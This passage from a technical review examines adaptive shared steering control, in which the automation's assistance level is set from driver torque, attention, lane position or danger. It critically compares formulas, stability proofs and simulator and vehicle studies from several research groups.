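Engineers at the University of Valenciennes in France set the assistance level from the driver's steering torque and a camera's estimate of whether the driver is attentive, neither of which requires an armband. They also try to prove mathematically that the car stays stable while the assistance level changes, a problem the Michigan group handled by smoothing its inputs. Much of their evidence comes from computer simulations that model the driver with an equation.

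### One factor for torque and attention

Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Lateral Control with On-Line Adaptation of the Automation Degree*, multiply the automation's torque by a factor μ, which does the same job as β. Rearranged a little, and with the published constants, their rule is

θ = 1 − e^(−(2 × n × s)³)

μ = 0.25 + x⁴ / (1 + x⁴), where x = (θ − 0.5) / 0.38

Here n is the normalised driver torque, and s is the driver state, which runs from 0 (distracted or tired) to 1 (attentive). Nguyen and colleagues call θ the driver activity. They chose the constants to copy the U-shaped rule from the HAVEit project, so μ is close to 1 when activity is very low or very high and falls to 0.25 in between.

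| Normalised torque | μ, attentive (s = 1) | μ, half attentive (s = 0.5) | μ, distracted (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

When an attentive driver pushes with up to about half of maximum torque, Nguyen and colleagues' controller gives way, much as the Michigan controller does for a moderately loaded driver. Beyond that point the assistance returns, because Nguyen and colleagues take heavy effort as a sign that the driving task is difficult and the driver needs help. That makes sense on a sharp bend, where the driver and the automation are turning the wheel the same way. But if the driver is pushing against the automation to avoid something it has missed, pushing harder restores its full resistance. The Michigan formula denied only overloaded and underloaded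 drivers the ability to override the automation.

The rule also depends only on the product of torque and attention. Oddly, this means that a driver steering at full force faces a quarter of the automation's torque when half attentive and all of it when fully attentive.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule in three simulations without human drivers. In one, the simulated driver attempted a lane change that the automation did not know about. For the first five seconds the driver state was 0, and the automation blocked the manoeuvre at full assistance. The state then switched to 1, μ fell to 0.25 and the lane change succeeded. The automation's unscaled torque was at its limit of 15 (presumably newton metres) in both periods, so its contribution would have dropped from 15 to 3.75. This response is sensible if the camera classifies the driver correctly, but an alert driver whom it misclassifies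 would have to steer against the full 15.

In practice the signal may well be binary. Perozzi, Oudainia and colleagues (2022), in *Driver Assisted Lane Keeping with Conflict Management Using Robust Sliding Mode Controller*, use nearly the same rule and note that driver monitoring units generally give a binary output. The middle column of the table would then never apply. If the monitor's output switched while a driver was pushing at half force, μ would jump from 0.26 to 1.00.

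### Why a moving level needs its own proof

A designer can fix the assistance level and check that the car settles back into its lane after a gust of wind. Even if the car passes this check at every level, it may not settle while the level is changing.

Steering guidance can be modelled as a spring that pulls the wheel towards a target angle, with a little friction. At any fixed stiffness, a displaced wheel swings back and forth less and less until it stops. But the swings can grow if the spring softens to a quarter of its stiffness whenever the wheel moves away from the target and stiffens again whenever it moves back. The wheel then passes the target at the speed the stiff spring gave it, and the soft spring takes twice as far to stop it as the stiff spring would. Without friction, each swing is twice as wide as the last. Even if friction took a fifth off every swing, the swings would still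 grow by 60% each time. The extra energy comes from the motor, which stiffens the spring while the wheel is off target.

Adaptive assistance can come close to this pattern. It weakens while the driver pushes away from the automation's path and returns when the driver relaxes, which made the joystick in Hilte's experiment overshoot the centre line.

To rule out growing swings, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero when the car is on target and positive everywhere else. If it always falls, whatever the speed and assistance level, the car must settle. Because it is impossible to check every combination, Nguyen and colleagues write the car's equations as a weighted mix of eight extreme cases and have a computer search for one function that falls in all of them. The same function serves every assistance level, so the result holds however fast the level μ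 changes, even when the camera's classification of the driver switches abruptly. The paper states the theorem but omits the proof for lack of space.

### What the proof covers

The guarantee applies at speeds from 9 to 25 m/s, with μ between 0.25 and 1 and a crosswind force of up to 1,200 N. The front of the car must stay within 1.75 m of the lane centre, and its heading must stay within 5 degrees of the road's direction. The steering angle of the road wheels must not change faster than 6 degrees a second, a rate that a hard swerve can exceed. The proof does not cover the simulated manoeuvre in which the driver overruled the automation, because a full lane change moves the car more than 1.75 m.

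The proof also represents the driver as an equation, in which the driver's torque is a weighted sum of two visual angles, one to a near point on the road and one to a far point, with fixed weights and no delay. This modelled driver always wants to follow the lane, so "stable" means that the car returns to the lane centre when the driver wants it there. The proof does not show whether a driver who wants to leave the lane can do so.

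The proof also does not support the U-shaped curve. Any rule that kept μ between 0.25 and 1 would satisfy it, including one that gave the most help to the drivers who needed it least. The Valenciennes designers picked their curve by hand, as the Michigan group did. The proof lets them do without the smoothing that the Michigan group needed to keep its truck from rolling over. However, the vehicle model in the proof has no roll motion, so the proof could not have ruled out a rollover.

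The controller also needs the car's sideways velocity, which ordinary cars do not measure directly. The group's *Online adaptation of the authority level for shared lateral control* addresses this with a controller that works from measured outputs.

The group has also tested related designs on driving simulators. *Driver-Automation Cooperative Approach for Shared Steering Control Under Multiple System Constraints* reports tests with a human driver on a dynamic simulator. Perozzi and colleagues ran their controller on SHERPA, a high-fidelity vehicle simulator. They added a sharing parameter that depends on both torques, and report that it cut conflict by 65% and steering workload by 86%. Those figures compare the controller with and without the new parameter, not adaptive assistance with fixed assistance, and the abstract doesn't give the number of drivers.

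### Measuring agreement

Opposing torques make the driver work harder and can spoil the manoeuvre. In *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022) used a model of the human body to simulate a driver overtaking another vehicle while sharing the steering wheel with an automated co-driver. When the two had the same plan, the simulated driver performed better with less effort. When their plans differed, the manoeuvres became unsafe and the effort rose. No people drove in the study, but the group matched the stiffness of the model's arms to measurements from eight volunteers.

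Nguyen, Rath and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness*, measure agreement directly, which makes the camera unnecessary. Their cooperativeness index is the integral, over a time window, of the driver's torque multiplied by the automation's:

CI = ∫ T_d × T_a dt

If the driver applies 0.5 Nm and the automation 1 Nm in the same direction for one second, the index is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = +0.5. If they push in opposite directions, it is −0.5. The index accumulates over time, so three seconds of pushing together followed by one second of pushing in opposite directions leave it at +1.0. If the driver applies no torque, the index is zero, which is as ambiguous as torque alone.

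Nguyen and colleagues write that the automation should drop to its minimum level when the index falls below a threshold, leaving the driver in charge. Their formulas appear to do the opposite. They scale the index to run from 0 to 1, then calculate the driver activity as

η = 1 − e^(−σ₁ × CI^σ₂ × n^σ₃)

where the three σ values are tuning constants. The assistance factor Γ is a U-shaped function of η, like μ, with a minimum of 0.2. If the strongest conflict scales to an index of 0, η is 0 and Γ is 1.00, its highest value. The minimum occurs when η is 0.5, at some middling level of cooperation. The paper does not explain how it scales a negative index, and it reports low assistance during conflict in the simulation, so the program may have differed from the printed formulas.

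### A less cautious proof and a small benefit

The 2021 proof uses a Lyapunov function that varies with speed and assistance level. This makes it easier to find a controller that satisfies the proof's conditions, but it limits how fast those quantities may change. Γ may change by at most 6 per second, fast enough to go from 0.2 to 1 in 0.13 seconds. In the printed formula, Γ changes by at most 3 for each unit of driver activity, so the limit holds only while the activity changes by no more than 2 per second. The design does not enforce that bound on activity when a driver suddenly grabs the wheel.

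The car's equations also depend on speed, through the terms v, 1/v and 1/v². Nguyen and colleagues replace all three with straight-line functions of one variable, which cuts the number of extreme cases from 16 to four. The formula for 1/v is exact, but at the top speed of 25 m/s the one for v gives 13.9 m/s and the one for 1/v² gives a negative number. The guarantee strictly applies to these approximate equations, which fit the real car poorly at motorway speeds.

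The paper's evidence that the design works comes from simulated drives along a winding track that compare three controllers sharing the wheel with a virtual driver. The first was designed for a car without a driver and the second with the driver model included, and both give full assistance. The third is the second with Γ allowed to vary. The table shows the worst conflict, measured as the most negative product of the two torques, when the simulated car differed from the one assumed in the design.

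| Road | Error in vehicle model | Designed without driver, fixed | Designed with driver, fixed | Designed with driver, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5% | −9.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Dry | 25% | −8.3 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Slippery | 5% | −23.6 | −15.5 | −14.6 |
| Slippery | 25% | −23.0 | −8.2 | −13.0 |

On a dry road, including a driver model in the design cut the worst conflict by nearly two-thirds, while adapting the assistance changed it by less than 2%. On a slippery road, adaptation reduced the worst conflict by 6% in one case and increased it by 59% in the other. Adaptation did slightly better when the errors were in the driver's steering behaviour instead of the car's, reducing the worst conflict by 4 to 13%. The largest distance from the lane centre differed by less than 4 cm between fixed and adaptive assistance in all four cases.

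Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the adaptive controller outperforms the others, but their figures suggest that most of the gain came from designing the controller around a driver, and that this gain is available at a fixed assistance level. The simulation was also a poor test of adaptation, because in the main run the virtual driver applied only about a fifth as much torque as the automation, and both were trying to follow the same lane.

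### Giving the driver the lead when the index is negative

A design from Shanghai Jiao Tong University turns the same index into a simpler rule. Hu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles*, blend steering angles instead of adding torques. The automation's share of the steering command is

σ = 0.5 + 5 × CI

where CI is now the integral, over the last five seconds, of the driver's steering angle multiplied by the automation's, in radians. The two have equal shares when the index is zero. When it is negative, the driver has the larger share.

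One of the simulated roads has a bend with a 31.5 m radius, which requires a road-wheel angle of about 0.09 radians. At the simulated speed of 15 m/s, the bend takes about 3.3 seconds. If the driver and the automation both steer at that angle throughout, the index reaches 0.027 and the automation's share rises to 0.64. If they steered at the same angle in opposite directions, its share would fall to 0.36.

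The five-second window makes this slow. A driver who has agreed with the automation for five seconds and then steers equally hard the other way needs two and a half seconds to bring the index back to zero, and the automation has the larger share until then. Hu and colleagues describe the driver's lead as useful in emergency manoeuvres, but most emergencies would be over by that point.

Their proof covers less than the Valenciennes proofs. It shows that the automatic controller is stable when it steers alone, at constant speed and on a road of constant curvature. The controller's design ignores the driver, and the proof doesn't extend to the blended command or to a changing σ. The paper is mainly about self-triggering, in which the controller calculates when it will next need to update its command instead of updating at fixed intervals. This cut the number of updates from 18,000 to 4,724 on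 a 1,300 m loop.

Hu and colleagues report that the car kept to its lane better with the adaptive share than with fixed shares of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The driver was again simulated and was following the same road as the automation, so the simulations did not test the case in which the two disagree and the rule gives the driver the lead.

### Automation that stiffens against the driver

*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2020) allows the automation to hold firm as well as give way when it disagrees with the driver. The paper models the driver and the automation as two springs with dampers, each pulling the wheel towards its own target angle, and lets the automation vary its stiffness and damping. At every step, the controller predicts a short time ahead and chooses the changes in stiffness and damping that minimise a weighted sum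 of the wheel's distance from the driver's target, its distance from the automation's target, and the torque between the driver and the automation.

The weights depend on how stiff the driver's arms are. If they are stiff enough to steer safely, the system is in "autopilot" mode, with a weight of 0.2 on the driver's target, 0.8 on the torque between the driver and the automation, and none on the automation's target. If they are too loose, it is in "active safety" mode, with 0.8 on the automation's target, 0.2 on the torque and none on the driver's target. In the simulations, the driver and the automation have both detected an obstacle and steer to avoid it, either in the same direction or in opposite ones.

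| | Stiff arms (autopilot) | Loose arms (active safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Automation softens | Automation stiffens |
| Opposite directions | Automation softens, wheel follows driver | Automation stiffens, wheel follows automation |

Whether the automation stiffens or loosens depends on how stiff the driver's arms are, regardless of whether the two agree. If they disagree and the driver's arms are loose, the automation stiffens even though this increases the conflict.

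Izadi and Ghasemi's fixed baseline shows why neither the driver nor the automation should always stay stiff. Both had the same stiffness, and when they steered in opposite directions, their torques cancelled and the wheel stayed almost straight, which kept the car heading towards the obstacle. At rest, the wheel sits at the average of the two targets, weighted by stiffness. If the driver's target is 1 radian left and the automation's is 0.9 radians right, equal stiffness leaves the wheel 0.05 radians left. If the driver's stiffness is 1 Nm per radian and the automation lowers its own to 0.2, the wheel settles at 0.68 radians left. If the driver's is 0.1 and the automation raises its own to 1, the wheel settles at 0.73 radians right. Either result avoids the obstacle if there is room on that side.

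However, arm stiffness is a doubtful guide to whether the driver's or the automation's steering should prevail. Automation that has not detected a cyclist on the right would override a relaxed driver who has seen the cyclist. The simulation also supplied values that a car would have to estimate, including the driver's target and stiffness.

Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, tried to estimate both from the sensors in a mass-produced steering system. They are sceptical of designs that vary the controller's gains with driver activity, because they consider no available sensor reliable enough. Their system keeps the angle-tracking controller at full strength. It converts the driver's torque into an allowed deviation from the automation's path and adjusts the resistance the driver feels. If the driver holds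 a deviation long enough, the automation replans its path to include it.

They tested parts of the system with people at the wheel, on a test bench, in a driving simulator and in a car travelling at 60 km/h. Marcano and colleagues found few tests in real vehicles, so this work goes further than most. They could check the stiffness estimates only with a motor in place of the driver, because a driver's true stiffness was unknown. The estimates followed changes in stiffness but oscillated, and they were too high when the driver's input was steady. In Izadi and Ghasemi's scheme, such an overestimate would make the automation yield to a driver who was barely holding the wheel.

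## Assistance set by the danger of the situation, alone or with driver state

Torque, grip, gaze and workload all provide information about the driver, but each can be misleading. An alternative is to set the assistance by how close the vehicle is to danger, regardless of the driver's condition. A drowsy driver in the middle of the lane then gets little help, while an alert driver about to cross the line gets a lot. This approach uses the lane and motion sensing that the automation needs anyway.

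### Help only outside a band

The simplest version assists only when the car is outside a set band around the lane centre. A simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology compared this with continuous guidance. Thirty-two people drove a winding single-lane road at a fixed 100 km/h, once with each of five settings, while clicking a button whenever a red square appeared.

The band setting applied torque only when the car's predicted position one second ahead was more than 0.5 m from the lane centre. A second version switched on at the same threshold but kept steering until the predicted distance fell to 0.1 m. The two continuous settings always steered towards the centre, one twice as strongly as the other.

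| Measure | No guidance | Band | Band with return to centre | Continuous | Continuous, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping error | 0.23 m | 0.21 m | 0.19 m | 0.16 m | 0.14 m |
| Largest distance from centre | 0.77 m | 0.60 m | 0.55 m | 0.59 m | 0.55 m |
| Driver's torque | 0.64 Nm | 0.67 Nm | 0.74 Nm | 0.85 Nm | 0.93 Nm |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 35 | 33 | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
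| Largest distance in a bend after shutdown | 0.46 m | 0.46 m | 0.48 m | 0.56 m | 0.68 m |

All four kinds of guidance prevented large errors about equally well. Continuous guidance also kept cars closer to the centre and felt like less work, but drivers applied more torque, partly because some of them resisted it. Others almost let go of the wheel. The double-strength setting could keep the average error to 0.16 m with nobody holding the wheel, less than unaided drivers averaged.

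The last row shows what happened when the guidance switched off without warning after about six minutes, just before a bend. Drivers who had used the band steered as they would have without it, because it had been active for only about 3% of the drive and most of them could not tell that it had gone. Drivers had come to rely on the continuous guidance, and those with the double-strength setting strayed 0.68 m on average. A car 1.8 m wide has 0.9 m to spare on each side in that 3.6 m lane, so given the spread between drivers, perhaps one in five would have crossed the line.

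The experimenters thought these after-effects less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. The shortest time to lane crossing after the shutdown was 3.7 seconds with the strong setting, against 2.4 seconds for unaided drivers. But the first figure covers 14 seconds of driving and the second more than six minutes, which gives far more chances for a short time to occur. In the same bend, the shortest time for unaided drivers averaged 5.2 seconds.

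A band also works in a real vehicle. In *Haptic Lane-Keeping Assistance for Truck Driving*, Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020) had 15 Volvo employees with truck licences drive a 2.5 m wide truck around a test track at 85 km/h. The truck had 0.55 m to spare on each side, so the bands switched on at 0.4 m. While drivers did a visual search task on a tablet, the average number of lane departures per stretch of track fell from 1.02 without assistance to between 0.33 and 0.38 with a band or continuous guidance. Without the tablet, the reduction was not significant.

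On the track, continuous guidance was no safer than the bands, but drivers liked it better than the plain band, which suddenly applied 1.5 Nm of torque. Drivers tended to drive about 20 cm right of the lane centre when they weren't distracted, and several disliked being pulled away from their chosen position. Roozendaal and colleagues did not test what happens when the assistance fails.

### Stiffness that follows time to lane crossing

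A band switches assistance on or off based on a single distance. Time to lane crossing is a better measure of danger because it also accounts for speed, heading, road curvature and lane width. In a Delft master's thesis, *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, Zwaan (2018) used it to scale the assistance smoothly.

The factor that varies is slightly different from β, which multiplies the automation's whole torque. Zwaan's controller always supplies 80% of the torque needed to follow its path, plus a correction for errors, and varies only the stiffness of a virtual spring around its target wheel angle. When driver and automation want the same angle, the spring does nothing at any setting. With time to lane crossing t between 0 and 2 seconds, the stiffness in newton metres per degree is

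K = 0.0085 + 0.017 × (1 + cos(π × (t + 2) / 4))

Above 2 seconds, K stays at 0.0085. Once the car has left the lane, K stays at 0.0255 so that the driver can still overrule the assistance. Zwaan took the 2-second threshold from research in which drivers on straight roads corrected their course at 1.3 seconds on average, and 2 seconds would be a safe margin for nearly all of them.

| Time to lane crossing | Stiffness | Torque when driver and automation differ by 10 degrees |
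|---|---|---|
| 2 s or more | 0.0085 Nm per degree | 0.09 Nm |
| 1.5 s | 0.0098 Nm per degree | 0.10 Nm |
| 1 s | 0.0135 Nm per degree | 0.13 Nm |
| 0.5 s | 0.0190 Nm per degree | 0.19 Nm |
| 0 s | 0.0255 Nm per degree | 0.26 Nm |

Most of the change comes in the last second. Even the top setting is gentle, at about 1.5 Nm per radian, a quarter of the stiffness of the weak automation in the Michigan emergency study. Zwaan chose it because it was the highest stiffness that drivers in a pilot test would accept when it was on all the time.

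Of the two versions, the symmetric one stiffens the wheel in both directions according to whichever lane edge the car would reach sooner. This hinders a driver who is steering back to safety, so the asymmetric version uses the time to the edge the driver is pushing towards. A driver drifting left meets a stiff wheel when pushing left and a loose one when pushing right. The asymmetric version uses the direction of the driver's torque but does not estimate the driver's state of mind.

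### Fourteen drivers on wide and narrow lanes

Fourteen current or former Delft students drove a simulated road at 24 m/s with each version, with fixed low stiffness, with fixed high stiffness, and with no assistance. The lane alternated between 3.6 m and 2.2 m wide, so that time to lane crossing would fall on the narrow stretches. In *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) report that adaptive assistance gave safety margins similar to those with fixed high stiffness, with less conflict torque.

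The conflict result holds on straights and wide curves. On wide curves, drivers pushed against the stiff controller 30% of the time and against the others about 11% of the time. The torques were small, averaging below 0.1 Nm.

But the low fixed stiffness produced as little conflict as the adaptive versions, and its safety margins were almost as good. Zwaan compared the shortest tenth of each driver's times to lane crossing. All the controllers did better than unaided driving, and they differed significantly from each other only on narrow curves, where the symmetric version did better than the low stiffness. Stiffness hardly affected the margins, so it means little that the adaptive versions matched the stiff controller. Zwaan suggests that the automation's path was partly responsible, because it cut corners more sharply than the drivers did.

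The claim of lower workload also needs care. Drivers applied less torque with the adaptive versions than with the stiff controller, and on narrow stretches they reversed the wheel less often than with the low stiffness. But their ratings of workload (NASA-TLX), satisfaction and usefulness did not differ between controllers. Adaptation seems to have combined two modest benefits that drivers didn't notice.

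The adaptive versions also spent most of their time near the bottom of their range. The symmetric version averaged 0.0087 Nm per degree on wide stretches, practically the low setting, and about 0.012 on narrow ones, roughly a fifth of the way to the top. On narrow stretches, the asymmetric version averaged around 10% less than the symmetric one, too small a difference to change how anyone steered. Part of the reason for the low averages is that variations in the car's rate of turn were about three and a half times larger than Zwaan's prediction formula was set to allow for, so the controller overestimated the time left and helped late and weakly.

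Danger signals can also be noisy. Zwaan and colleagues found that time to lane crossing fluctuated suddenly on narrow stretches of road, which sometimes changed the torque abruptly. They had not yet established whether this disturbed drivers.

A more serious weakness is that time to lane crossing does not account for obstacles. When a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a cyclist, time to lane crossing falls and the wheel stiffens against the swerve. With the wheel 30 degrees from the automation's target, the spring alone would resist with up to 0.77 Nm, compared with 0.26 Nm when the rule detects no danger. The asymmetric version would resist just as much, because the driver is pushing towards the lane edge.

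### Combining the scene with the driver

The Shanghai design with the cyclists behind parked cars, described in *A Novel Human–Machine Shared Control Strategy with Adaptive Authority Allocation*, uses both the danger of the situation and the driver's state. Three hidden Markov models each take one second of data and produce a score from 0 to 100.

| What the score describes | Inputs | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
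| Complexity of the traffic scene | Speed, distance from lane centre, heading | 0.90 |
| Distraction by watching for cyclists | Horizontal gaze position, rate of turn, distance from lane centre | 0.72 |
| Poor light, as a stand-in for fatigue | Pupil height, distance from lane centre, steering | 0.81 |

The developers started with about 20 measurements and kept the three that contributed most to each classification. Distance from the lane centre was among those kept for all three classifications. The driver scores therefore partly reflect what the vehicle is doing, and a car that drifts can raise all of them at once.

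The complexity score uses no data about other vehicles. The developers labelled cut-ins and lane changes as complex and following another car as simple, then trained the model on their own car's motion. A car changing lanes is off centre and at an angle, so the model probably detects the manoeuvre more than the difficulty. That would explain its high accuracy. It would also explain why the automation's share peaked twice in the test drives, which the developers link to the driver changing lanes to overtake.

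The automation's share of the steering is the average of a base factor and an increment. The base factor rises with complexity and falls as the driver's command departs from the automation's. The increment rises with distraction and poor light, and follows the same U-shaped curve as the Michigan formula, with the same constants. When the increment reaches 1, it contributes 0.5 to the average, so the automation keeps at least half of the steering however strongly the driver disagrees.

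The measure of disagreement is also lower for a driver who barely steers than for one who matches the automation exactly. It is the ratio of the driver's steering to the automation's, with 0.5 added to each. Perfect agreement gives 1, but if the automation steers 0.3 and the driver 0.1 the same way, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

The three test drivers drove in good light without cyclists and on a rainy night with twelve cyclists. The advantage over a fixed half-and-half blend was smaller in the harder condition, though it should have been larger if reading the driver's state helps.

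| Measure | Easy, fixed | Easy, adaptive | Hard, fixed | Hard, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from lane centre | 0.23 m | 0.18 m | 0.23 m | 0.21 m |
| Time to lane crossing | 10.1 s | 11.5 s | 9.9 s | 9.8 s |
| Time to collision | 5.4 s | 5.2 s | 5.3 s | 5.4 s |
| Automation's steering load | 122 | 49 | 112 | 61 |

The steering load is the automation's command multiplied by its share. The developers treat it as a sign of conflict, but it includes no driver input and falls whenever the formula lowers the share.

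The developers also ran two earlier adaptive rules through the same scenes, one based on the driver's torque and distraction and the other on time to collision and steering angle. This is the closest to a direct comparison between adapting to the driver and adapting to the danger. The two rules' distances from the lane centre were within about a centimetre of each other in both conditions, and the combined design beat both. The fixed blend also beat both on time to lane crossing, which counts against either kind of adaptation. With three drivers, none of these rankings is secure, and the developers did not test their own design with one kind of signal removed.

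### Judging the driver by the steering

Gaze and physiology are indirect evidence of whether a driver has noticed a hazard. *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that evaluates the driver's response instead. For any position and speed near an obstacle, the system estimates a value V, which is negative if steering and braking can still avoid a collision and positive if they can't. A second value, Q, is the same estimate, assuming the driver's present action comes first. Zhao and colleagues trained both on more than 300 real avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers, artificially expanded to 31 million samples.

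The driver's insight is the ratio Q / V, limited to between 0 and 1. If the best available action gives V = −10 and the driver's action gives Q = −3, insight is 0.3. A driver who is already taking the best action scores 1, and one whose action would make the collision unavoidable scores 0.

The other input, ability, is

ability = 1 / (1 + α × (V + C))

where α and C are constants. It depends only on V, and so on the position of the car. A novice and a racing driver in the same spot get the same score. Despite its name, ability measures how much danger the car is in, and insight is the only part that concerns the driver.

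The automation's share of the steering is then

γ = max(γ_min, (1 − S_i) × (1 − S_a))

S_i and S_a are insight and ability after each has passed through an S-shaped curve, and γ_min is a small share that the automation always keeps. If S_i and S_a are both 0.1, because the car is close to the obstacle and the driver is doing nothing useful, γ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the driver then steers well and S_i rises to 0.9, γ drops to 0.09. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, either safety or sensible steering is enough to keep the automation's share low. None of the workload rules has this property, which directly addresses the case of an overloaded driver who still steers correctly.

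This method depends on the automation detecting the hazard. If the automation misses a cyclist on an otherwise clear road, V looks safe and the driver rightly has almost full control. But if the driver swerves away from that cyclist towards a barrier the automation has detected, it scores the swerve as poor insight and steers against it.

In simulation with a modelled driver, the scheme avoided the obstacle in 93% of runs at an insight of 0.3, compared with 84% and 89% for two other learned controllers. At an insight of 0.7, all three avoided it in every run. Zhao and colleagues then tested the scheme in a full-size electric car with steer-by-wire, driven at 12.5 m/s on a closed road, where the system detected an obstacle 15 m ahead. They report results for two drivers in the most dangerous version of the test. One driver's car scraped the obstacle with the comparison controller, and neither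 driver's car did with the new scheme.

One of the four outcomes was a scrape. Zhao and colleagues also tested the comparison controller without a live driver, at least in the main test, feeding it steering looked up from the drives with their own system. They did not include a fixed share. The gap between the driver's and the automation's steering was smaller for one driver but larger for the other.

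### Which signal arrives first

A car travelling at 12.5 m/s reaches an obstacle detected 15 m ahead in 1.2 seconds. Zhao's controller updates every hundredth of a second, while the Michigan gaze measures take up to five seconds to settle. In a sudden emergency, only the state of the car, of these signals, can change in time.

Slow drift is different because gaze gives an earlier warning than time to lane crossing. Suppose a driver at 24 m/s looks down at a phone with the car pointing half a degree off course, 0.9 m from the line. The car moves sideways at 0.21 m/s and would cross after 4.3 seconds. The Delft rule begins to respond only after 2.3 seconds, when the time to lane crossing, extrapolated in a straight line, falls below 2 seconds. The second Michigan design starts to add assistance as soon as the eyes leave the road. Because of its smoothing, however, it has added only 0.11 to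 0.18 to β by the time the Delft rule responds, so it loses most of the benefit of the earlier warning.

The early warning also leads to unnecessary assistance, because most glances away from the road end harmlessly. A gaze rule stiffens the wheel for all of them, and a workload rule stiffens it based on estimates that can be wrong one time in three. A rule based on lane position does not act until the car is leaving its path. If the automation is tracking the lane correctly, the car may never drift, and the driver needs no extra help.

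Only driver signals can distinguish a mistake from a decision. A car heading for the lane line looks the same whether the driver is asleep or pulling out to overtake, but eyes on the road, a turn signal or a firm push on the wheel would separate the two. A controller could use the danger of the situation to decide when to act and the driver's signals to decide whether to hold back. It would then depend much less on an exact estimate of workload.

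## A real car with a driver camera: the Tecnalia tests

Tecnalia, a research centre in the Basque Country, has a system that adjusts steering assistance using the car's position in the lane and a camera pointed at the driver. Its researchers developed the system in a simulator and have since tested a version in a real car. The first version varied the assistance smoothly, while the one in the car switches between three modes.

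### A controller that plans its torque

Marcano, Tango and colleagues (2021), in *From the Concept of Being “the Boss” to the Idea of Being “a Team”*, describe the simulator version, which uses model predictive control. The controller predicts the car's motion over the next 1.5 seconds, or about 35 metres at 85 km/h. It then searches for the sequence of steering torques with the lowest total penalty for distance from the path, sharp turning and the torque itself. It applies the start of that sequence, then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

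The assistance level here is an authority A, in newton metres, which caps the automation's torque at anything from 0 to 15 Nm. It also sets a factor

λ = 2.2 × max(A, 3) − 5.5

which multiplies the rate at which the torque changes. Higher authority therefore makes the automation respond faster as well as push harder.

A stiffer wheel is more likely to oscillate. To prevent this, Marcano and colleagues increase the damping from its normal value b to

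b_λ = b × √((λ + 1) / 2)

| Authority A | λ | Damping, compared with normal | Resistance when the wheel turns at 90 degrees a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nm | 1.1 | 1.0 times | 1.0 Nm |
| 6 Nm | 7.7 | 2.1 times | 2.1 Nm |
| 10 Nm | 16.5 | 3.0 times | 3.0 Nm |
| 15 Nm | 27.5 | 3.8 times | 3.9 Nm |

They tested this by having a driver steer about 2 m off centre and let go, at five levels of authority. Without the extra damping, the oscillations were larger at higher authority, but the car settled when the damping was added. The damping also resists the driver, so at high authority a quick swerve takes about 2 to 3 Nm more torque, even before the automation pushes towards its own path. The calculation assumes constant authority, so it does not rule out the growing oscillations that changing authority can cause, which the Valenciennes proofs address.

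### Rules for a distracted driver

A neural network estimates the driver's head position from the camera image and produces a distraction score between 0 and 1. A fuzzy inference system, which calculates a number from rules written in words, combines this score with the car's distance from the lane centre to set the authority. For example, if distraction is high and the distance is medium, authority is high. A reading can belong partly to two labels, so authority changes smoothly between them. The table gives the approximate authority for each combination.

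| Driver | On the centre line | 0.3 m off | 1.15 m off | At the lane edge (1.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0 to 0.5 Nm | 0 to 0.5 Nm | 2 Nm | 6 Nm |
| Partly distracted | 2 Nm | 2 Nm | 6 Nm | 15 Nm |
| Distracted | 2 to 6 Nm | 6 Nm | 15 Nm | 15 Nm |

Marcano and colleagues wanted the automation to intervene as little as possible, so even a distracted driver gets only moderate help while the car is well placed in the lane. They also put safety above comfort, so the automation may overpower a distracted driver who is leaving the lane. They describe 10 Nm of torque as strong but possible to override, and 15 Nm is the most the simulator's motor can produce.

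These rules ignore the driver's torque, unlike the Michigan formulas. They also stiffen the wheel against a driver who swerves out of the lane to avoid an obstacle, as the Delft rule does. If the camera classifies the driver as distracted, the authority at the edge is 15 Nm instead of 6 Nm. The camera could misclassify a driver who is checking a blind spot as distracted, because the driver turns their head just before moving sideways. It would probably classify a driver who is lost in thought but facing forward as attentive.

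### Five drivers and a touchscreen

Four men and a woman aged 21 to 49, all with some connection to automated-driving research, tested the system. They drove a simulated motorway for six minutes at 85 km/h while the car controlled its own speed. Every 20 seconds, a sound prompted them to turn to a touchscreen on their right and press a button for two seconds, keeping their left hand on the wheel.

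Each person drove with no assistance and with three kinds of help. Lane keeping applied up to 3 Nm only when the car approached the edge of the lane. Lane centring steered continuously towards the centre with a fixed authority of 3 Nm. The adaptive system followed the fuzzy rules.

| Mode | Lane position during distraction | Driver's torque, compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Cars left the lane | – |
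| Lane keeping | No departures, shortest time to lane crossing 0.76 s | Lowest of the three |
| Lane centring, fixed | Close to the centre | Higher when attentive, similar when distracted |
| Adaptive | Close to the centre | Lower |

Because it included a lane-centring condition, this is one of the few studies to compare adaptive with fixed assistance. Both systems kept the car in its lane about equally well. The adaptive system strayed slightly more from the centre when drivers were attentive and slightly less when they were distracted. Its clearest advantage was that drivers had less to push against. While they were attentive, its authority was about 1 Nm, a third of the fixed setting.

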